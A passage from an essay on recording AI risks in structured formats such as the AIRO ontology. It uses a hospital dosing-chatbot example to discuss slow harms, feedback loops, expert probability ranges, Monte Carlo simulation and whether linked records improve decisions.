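For the chatbot, the second analyst can add an entry for the outdated data and link the wrong dose to it. The injury and the estimate stay the same, so the disagreement matters little within one company. It matters more between companies, because their hazard counts can't be compared if each company starts counting at a different point.

### Slow harms and feedback

A record with a field for an event suits an overdose better than a gradual change in society. Chin notes that no single event triggers the environmental harm from data centres, which builds up continuously, and finds it hard to name either a hazard or an event for the geopolitical risk. Forcing these into the format can produce entries with very little information. For example, "almost anything" accurately describes what might start a war, but it is too vague to help anyone design a safeguard.

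A better solution is to leave the event field empty and record a period and a measurement instead, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Gipiškis and colleagues define harm as a negative event *or* a negative social development, which allows this. If young pharmacists lose the habit of checking doses because the chatbot is usually right, the hospital could test them every year without the chatbot and record the share of errors they miss. The hospital would still have to work out how much of the decline the chatbot caused, because no recording format can establish that.

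In the same example, a harm can feed back into its source, because more wrong answers get through as the pharmacists check less carefully. Suppose the share that goes unchecked rises from 20% to 25% and then 30% in successive years. With the same 100 wrong answers a year and the same 10% chance of injury, the number of patients injured rises from 2 to 2.5 and then 3 on average. A figure recorded in the first year would be a third too low by the third year.

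Here the hospital can date its estimates and repeat them, but faster loops are harder to handle. In the Flash Crash of 2010, one large sell order set off selling by trading algorithms, and American share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost a trillion dollars. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that each algorithm was working as intended. A chain of entries could describe the crash after it happened, but to predict it an analyst would need to model how the algorithms react to one another. Chin recommends methods such as STPA for risks of this kind.

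### When nobody knows the probability

Many linked records would have an empty estimate field. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities to any of the six catastrophic risks. Golpayegani and colleagues ask for a likelihood, but their results for VioGén and Uber have no row for it, apparently because they left out rows for which neither case had information. They also couldn't find a severity for Uber.

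An empty field shows what somebody needs to find out. But a company can't compare the costs and benefits of two safeguards when the data it needs are missing, so it may have to ask experts for estimates.

Experts can give ranges. Suppose they believe that between 10% and 40% of the chatbot's wrong answers go unchecked, and that between 5% and 20% of those injure a patient. The extremes are

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 and 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 injuries a year

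A Monte Carlo simulation draws thousands of values from such ranges and shows how often each result occurs, so the company can see whether 8 is a realistic possibility or a remote one. New data can then correct the experts. If they say 20% of wrong answers go unchecked, and the analyst gives their opinion the same weight as 50 observed answers, a test in which pharmacists miss 60 of 200 wrong answers changes the figure to

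(0.2 × 50 + 60) / (50 + 200) = 0.28

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends both techniques, but warns that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. Vaguer ratings can hide large differences. On the shortest scale that Esteves and colleagues offer, "low" likelihood covers everything from 0 to 0.25, so a 1 in 50,000 chance and a 1 in 5 chance would get the same rating.

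### Does separate recording improve decisions?

The arithmetic about the night pharmacist is an argument that separate entries *should* lead to better choices. Evidence that they do is indirect.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* credits risk management built around risk modelling for dramatic gains in safety in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It sensibly calls the modelling only part of the explanation, since these industries also have strict regulators and decades of data. Even if modelling helped a great deal, we wouldn't know how much of the improvement came from recording hazards and harms in separate fields.

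Of 63 works that cite the original AIRO paper, 22 reuse the ontology in some form, and IBM has adopted its definition of risk as a state of uncertainty. This suggests that the classes are convenient to work with. *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect on users. It presents "AI Cards", summaries of an AI system and its risks that build on AIRO, and reports a survey on how useful people would find them for tasks such as complying with the AI Act. However, people who find the cards useful may still choose the wrong safeguard.

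A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give two groups of hospital managers the same facts about the chatbot, presented to one group as a mixed list with scores and to the other as a linked record. Each manager would then choose between the night pharmacist and the cleaner data. The researchers should also time both groups, because slightly better choices might not justify several more hours of paperwork.
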